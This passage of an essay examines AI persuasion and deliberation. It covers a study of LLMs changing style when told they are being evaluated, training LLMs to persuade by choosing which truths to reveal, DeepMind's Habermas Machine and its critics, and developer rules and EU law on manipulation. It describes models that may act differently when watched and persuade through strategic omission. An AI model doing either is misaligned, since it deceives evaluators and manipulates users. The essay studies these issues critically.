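Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) argue in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* that an LLM whose style depends on its audience is acting strategically, at least in a functional sense that doesn't require intentions. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI has consciousness. The instructions differed only in how they described the observers: researchers were watching and evaluating, researchers were watching but not evaluating, an automated AI system was evaluating, or nobody was watching.

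Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured how much the number of different words, as a share of all words, rose between the first and last rounds. This share rose by 24.9 per cent when the models read that university researchers were evaluating them, 20.6 per cent when they read that nobody was watching, and 17.7 per cent when they had an audience that didn't evaluate them. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant, so the data don't establish the difference between watched and unwatched models that the paper's title suggests. Messages for the audience were about 3 per cent longer.

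The researchers repeated four of the five versions and cite the nearly identical averages as a sign of reliability, but the match is too close to be reassuring. Debates within each version varied so much that the averages of two independent sets of 20 debates should typically differ by a percentage point or two, yet in three of the four versions they agreed to the first decimal place.

Even a reliable difference in style wouldn't amount to strategic action. The open canvasser isn't manipulating anyone when she uses longer words before a council committee than on a doorstep. A strategic speaker also needs a decision to influence, and these models had none. One of Risse's signs of argument among diplomats is that they say the same thing to different audiences. The models did rather well on this, since Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that the models took the same positions, at similar depth,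 whoever was supposed to be watching.

The paper raises a problem for anyone who tests AI systems by the standard. A chatbot that behaves differently when its instructions mention an evaluation might accept good objections from a researcher and dismiss the same objections from a voter. Changes in vocabulary don't show that this happens, but researchers could check by raising the same objections with and without mentioning an evaluation in the instructions.

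### Choosing what to reveal

The leaflet about 140 police visits showed that a campaign can mislead people with a true number. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) train LLMs in something close to this skill, which they describe as influence through what a speaker chooses to reveal, "without resorting to deception".

Some experiments start from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A Sender wants a Receiver to act in a certain way and can't change what the Receiver wants, but can decide how the Receiver gets information. Suppose a campaign wants a resident to vote for a shelter. She will do so only if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that the local hostel is full on cold nights. She currently puts the chance at 30 per cent, so she would vote no. The campaign commissions a survey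 and publishes its method beforehand. If the hostel is full, the survey always reports that it is. If the hostel has room, the survey still reports it as full in three cases out of seven.

Imagine 100 towns like hers. The hostel is full in 30, and the survey correctly reports all 30 as full. It has room in the other 70, but the survey wrongly reports 30 of those as full. A report of a full hostel is therefore right half the time, which is just enough to win the resident's vote. The campaign wins her vote in 60 towns, compared with 30 if the survey were perfectly accurate and none if there were no survey.

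The resident makes no mistake in this example. She knows the method and draws the right conclusion from the report, and her estimates still average 30 per cent across all the towns. The campaign has designed the information to suit itself, but openly, so it resembles the barrister more than the hired canvasser. She can object that the method is loose and ask for a better survey.

Cheng and You's training setup lacks this openness. One LLM plays the Sender and is given the true state of affairs and its goal. Another plays the Receiver, which gets the message, the initial odds and its own goals, but not the Sender's goals or any rule for choosing the message. The Sender's reward depends on how far the Receiver's final opinion favours the Sender's side. The reward is the same whatever the truth is, and it does not penalise false statements. If the Sender writes only true sentences, that is because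 of its instructions or earlier training.

Cheng and You report that even a small model with 3 billion parameters became much more persuasive through this training, and that the improvement carried over to LLM Receivers it hadn't trained with. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations, and their judgements suggested that the Receiver had changed its opinions in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. That supports using an LLM as a stand-in for a rational listener, but it doesn't show that the trained model would persuade real voters.

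The method could produce a very capable version of the hired canvasser. Even if the trained model never wrote a false sentence, it would have learned which true ones to leave out, and the resident wouldn't know they were missing. She could ask what it had omitted, but nothing in its training would lead it to tell her.

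## What has been tried to make AI dialogue meet such a standard?

The AI systems in those experiments argued for conclusions that somebody had chosen in advance. A designer can instead build a system that has no conclusion to defend and only helps people agree with one another. Google DeepMind tried this with a mediator it named after Habermas. Others, including a philosopher, two AI companies and the European Union, have written rules about how a system may influence people.

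### A mediator that meets everyone in private

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the "Habermas Machine". It works as a caucus mediator, someone who consults each party alone and then proposes a text they might all accept. Small groups of British adults, usually five people, used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

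1. Each person privately writes an opinion with reasons, 65 words long on average.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate "group statements" that try to express what the opinions have in common.
3. Another LLM, the "personalised reward model", predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings and shows the group the statements that do best.
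5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the group's real rankings decide the winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
8. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose five residents use the system to discuss the night shelter, and it drafts three statements. A favours opening the shelter, B favours opening it only if the hostel keeps its money, and C opposes it. The reward model predicts that two residents would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. On first choices alone, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. But three of the five would prefer B to A, and three would prefer B to C. Under the Schulze method, one of the voting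 rules that suit the system, a statement wins if it beats each of the others in these pairwise comparisons, so the residents see B. The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote.

Both LLMs were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, which the researchers trained further on participants' ratings and rankings. They removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

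### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people took part. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and would earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

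Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary also reports greater "perceived fairness" for the AI, but these judges saw no difference in whether the two kinds of statement summed up the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Participants' critiques improved the statements, which is more than any of the persuasion experiments showed. In three further samples, between 64 and 68 per cent of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. People may like a text better after working on it, so the researchers ran the experiment again with 245 new participants. All of them wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that never received them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements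 that used the critiques.

The participants' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one sample the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In 60 per cent of discussions, however, participants reported no change in their view.

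For comparison, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups moved no closer to agreement. The summary describes these people as having "directly exchanged views", but they could not reply to each other. The experiment therefore compares mediation with reading, and we don't know how mediation would compare with an hour of conversation. People also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the cause may be the private consultation and the shared text rather than anything specific to AI.

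The system's revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. By a measure of how close each text lay to each side's opinions, the first statements gave the minority a weight of 29 per cent, and the revised ones gave it 36 per cent. Participants, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

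Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups on five questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Nobody changed their position on Brexit. Unlike ordinary citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage.

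### Agreement without conversation

Palomo Hernández's main criticism in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) is that the participants never spoke to one another. By his count, each participant intervenes four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone. Nobody defends an opinion to someone who disputes it. He also objects that the system takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to let people reconsider what they prefer.

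The simulated election shows why this objection matters. The hired canvasser's employer ranked true sentences by the votes they won, and the Habermas Machine ranks statements by the approval it predicts. Neither ranking depends on whether a statement's reasons are good. If all five residents wrongly believed that the government's grant also pays for clearing snow, the system could rank a statement higher for repeating the mistake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. In Perelman's terms, it selects statements to persuade a particular audience, the five people who wrote the opinions, so the man who sleeps in the shoe shop doorway counts only if he is one of them.

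In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe thinks that AI could benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and whom it includes. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy as participants in communication.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, raised a different objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Association for Computing Machinery's BLOG@CACM. He pointed out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or understand the people they disagreed with. He thinks much of the benefit comes from the friction of talking to an opponent. He also worried that people who think an AI's text is neutral will examine it less critically. Tessler and colleagues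 did find that outside judges saw the AI's statements as less partisan than the human ones, but their study doesn't show whether this made anybody less careful.

*Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) calls the process "deliberation without citizens" and argues that participants who changed their position did so because an algorithm calculated what they would find acceptable, not because of an exchange between equals. This claim goes further than the evidence. The algorithm chose the text, but the participants read it, and it contained other people's reasons. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards their group's original views. We would expect this pattern if the reasons had some effect, but also if people simply like to agree with a well-written text.

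Habermas's principle (D) requires approval that people could give as participants in a discourse. The Habermas Machine obtains approval, some predicted and some real, without the discourse. A resident can write that the statement ignores her worry about the hostel, and the next draft will probably mention it. But she can't ask the person who wants the shelter what he would do about the hostel, and he doesn't have to respond to her worry.

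### Habermas's answer

Habermas, then 95, publicly rejected the system. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a post on the blog Habermas-Rawls, summarises an article that the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published on 16 April 2025. Habermas argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, and he thought they were using his name for publicity. They had never asked for his approval. DeepMind replied that it did not plan to put his name on any future project or service. The European Cultural Foundation circulated the article in English as *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) and presented the affair as a case of a company using a thinker without his consent.

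The researchers still use the name Habermas Machine in their own writing. Six days before the article appeared, they presented another paper on the system at Columbia University, and the paper's 2026 version keeps the name. DeepMind's promise was about projects and services, so a paper about an old experiment doesn't clearly break it.

Habermas could be wrong about whether the system meets his standard, so his disavowal doesn't settle the matter, but his critics and defenders have since compared the system with his texts. Tessler and colleagues explained the system's name by citing Habermas's claim that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replied that Habermas, in a 2022 article, even called consensus in politics "unattainable". This reading of Habermas is correct. Speakers have to be open to agreement for their exchange to count as argument,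 but an honest argument may end without it, as when the open canvasser and the resident argue well for an hour and still disagree.

### What a defender can answer

A group statement can record that people disagree and about what, so Palomo Hernández's complaint that the system always needs an agreement to finish is too strong. Tessler and colleagues compare this to "settled disagreement", in which people endorse a text as a fair account of their discussion without sharing every view in it. Participants could also record strong disagreement with any statement. His charge that the designers understand fairness as the greatest total satisfaction rests on the system's 2022 predecessor, for which the designers tested several ways of adding up people's scores. The 2024 version compares rankings instead, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they dislike an option.

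His criticism of the agenda was stronger. An LLM wrote the questions and the designers removed those they thought likely to provoke offensive comments, so the participants never decided what to discuss. He conceded that this selection process wasn't part of the mediator itself, which could work just as well on a question a town had chosen.

The researchers have accepted much of their critics' argument about conversation. At a public talk in Boston in February 2025, the political philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system helps people reach agreement by argument or only refines the common ground they already have. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler answered that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) conceded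 that people who never meet can't build the trust and empathy they may need to carry out their agreements.

They also defended privacy, and on this point Habermas's own rule against pressure supports them, because a private channel protects people from pressure better than an open meeting does. Someone who writes alone need not fear her neighbours' disapproval, and a loud speaker can't talk over her. The tenants whose landlord promised them lower rents for staying silent at the town meeting could have told the mediator what they thought, if it kept their opinions anonymous.

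The participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and the system didn't favour either side of a question. A resident who learned afterwards that a model had predicted her ranking would have little reason to withdraw her endorsement, because she had read and ranked the text herself. So the system resembles a clerk who reads everyone's letters and drafts a resolution that the town still has to debate, rather than the hired canvasser.

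Several of the researchers' proposals would bring the system closer to argument. People could see what the reward model predicted about them and correct it. Participants could add evidence or dispute each other's factual claims in a side discussion, much as users of X attach notes to misleading posts. A human chairman could use the AI's statement as a first draft. To involve 1,000 residents, the researchers suggest a hundred virtual tables of ten. Each table would produce a statement, and groups of tables would then repeat the process. Anybody could read the statements at each level and see where an objection had dropped out. None of these proposals has been tested as thoroughly as the original system.

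The experiments show that critiques changed the statement, but they did not test whether good critiques changed it more than bad ones, which matters more for the standard. If a bare complaint changed the statement as much as a well-argued critique, the system would be responding to displeasure rather than to reasons. A test that varies reasons and pressure separately would answer this, as it would for chatbots.

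Other developers are moving in the opposite direction. *Habermolt: Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026) objects that participants in a system like DeepMind's must still read, write and return as the discussion evolves. An AI representative would relieve them of this work. It might report a resident's opinion accurately, but an argument made only to her representative can't convince her.

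### Rules for persuasive machines

In 2012, before chatbots could argue, the philosopher Andreas Spahn applied Habermas's claims to machines that influence people. His article "And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?" dealt with persuasive technology, meaning devices and software designed to change what people think or do, such as a car that beeps until the driver fastens her seat belt. Spahn placed persuasion between manipulating people and convincing them, and asked what the ethics of communication requires of persuasion.

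He treated the device's messages as speech for which the designer is responsible, and held that they should be comprehensible, true, truthful and appropriate. He made comprehensibility a separate requirement, whereas Habermas made it a precondition of the other three. If a car's dashboard shows a wilting plant when the driver wastes fuel, she should be able to tell what the plant means, and the fuel figures behind it should be right.

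But a wilting plant isn't an argument, and a driver can't debate with it. Spahn therefore added guidelines for influence that goes beyond giving reasons. People should have consented beforehand, or at least be willing to consent if asked. The persuasion should leave them as much autonomy as possible. Ideally, like good teaching, it should also aim to become unnecessary, so that the driver learns to drive economically without the plant.

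The guideline on ending is the most distinctive because it rules out a system that keeps people dependent on it, even if everything the system tells them is true. The guidelines are weakest in relying on hypothetical consent. The housing director who let voters misunderstand the grant would say they'd thank her later. Unless people can eventually be asked whether they consent, a designer can claim they would agree to whatever suits his purpose.

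The developers' rules and the European law approach the question with different tests, as the table shows.

| Rules | Aim | Means | Openness to challenge | Harm | A chatbot built like the hired canvasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spahn's guidelines | Users should share it or be willing to accept it | True, sincere and fitting messages | Prior consent and as much autonomy as possible | Not a separate test | Fails |
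| Anthropic's constitution | Influence the system would rather not disclose is a warning sign | Evidence, sound argument and relevant emotion only | Protects the user's own reasoning | Decides whether the system may help others persuade | Fails, but its owner can get help with the wording |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No agenda of the system's own | No manipulation, concealment or slanted selection | Shouldn't change its stance merely to please | Limits help with manipulating others | Unclear, because the agenda is the owner's |
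| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Considers objective or effect | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only through the ability to make an informed decision | Required for a breach | Probably escapes |

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, its family of LLMs, in January 2026. The document describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, and the company uses it in training. The section on honesty permits Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses. King's speech would meet this standard, and so would the true sentence about nineteen people sleeping outdoors.

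The constitution adds a rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Habermas's analysis of undeclared aims. The hired canvasser would fail the constitution's rule, since he hides both his fee and the testing. The rule is harder to apply to an LLM than to him, because it relies on the system's own view of how it is influencing people, and the reasons models give for their answers are often not what produced them.

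These honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts. They don't cover a persuasive essay that a user has asked for, because both Claude and the user know it isn't a statement of Claude's opinion. Whether Claude should help somebody persuade a third person depends on the likely harm. So the canvasser's employer could make the ordinary request for thirty true sentences about rough sleeping, then test them on voters himself. The resident would get a sentence that Claude had written honestly for the employer, and only the employer would be concealing anything.

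In May 2024, OpenAI took a stricter approach in the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The assistant was not to try to change anyone's mind, and was to inform people without influencing them. That rule would have excluded the open canvasser as well as the hired one, and it was hard to follow because relevant facts often change people's minds. From February 2025, OpenAI asked the assistant to "seek the truth together" with the user. It must not steer people to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising only some viewpoints. The last two prohibitions would cover the leaflet about 140 police visits.

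The phrase "of its own" means the rule doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot on the town campaign's website, because the campaign gave the chatbot its agenda. Separate provisions limit help with manipulating the political views of particular people or groups but allow general persuasive writing. The employer's sentence is the same for every household, so it would count as general, even though he chose it by measuring its effect.

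The Model Spec comes closest of the four to requiring an assistant to respond to reasons. It tells the assistant not to flatter and not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. This would help the resident who wrote "That's wrong" twice and got an apology instead of the count. But these rules cover only half of openness to challenge, because a system can resist pressure and still ignore a good objection.

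Both companies write these rules for themselves and can change them. The rules describe intended behaviour, and a model may depart from them. A user who suspects that a system is manipulating her can compare its conduct with the published rules and use any breach as grounds for a complaint, but the complaint goes to the company that wrote them.

### The European prohibition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Another clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their age,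 a disability or their social or economic situation. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The condition about the decision is similar to asking whether the resident would still have voted for the shelter if she had known about the fee. The law also covers effects as well as objectives, so good intentions are no defense. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explained that a system may fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for instance because it learned the technique in training. That would cover the models in the persuasion experiments that were rewarded in training for changing opinions and then became less accurate.

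The Commission also distinguished manipulation from lawful persuasion in much the same terms as Habermas. Lawful persuasion is open about its purpose, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

The requirement of significant harm separates the law from any purely procedural standard. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards giving up smoking. The chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit lasts, so the ban doesn't apply. By Habermas's standard, an influence that the smoker can't notice is wrong however much it benefits him, because he has no chance to accept or reject it. The legislators had reason to set a threshold, because without one a ban backed by such fines would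 cover every advertisement that an AI system helped to write.

Suppose the town were in Ireland, where the Act applies, and the employer had replaced his canvasser with a chatbot that hid who was paying for it. Hiding this may well count as deceptive, and some voters would have decided otherwise if they had known who was paying. But the Commission treats significant harm mainly as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A resident who votes for a shelter because of a true statement suffers none of these, and the people who sleep outdoors may benefit. The Act doesn't cover the human canvasser, because it regulates AI systems.

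Other parts of the Act would apply to the chatbot. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums as high-risk, which means it requires documentation and human oversight but does not ban them. People must also be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The resident would learn from this notice that she was talking to a machine, but not that somebody had tried several dozen sentences on people like her and kept the one that worked.
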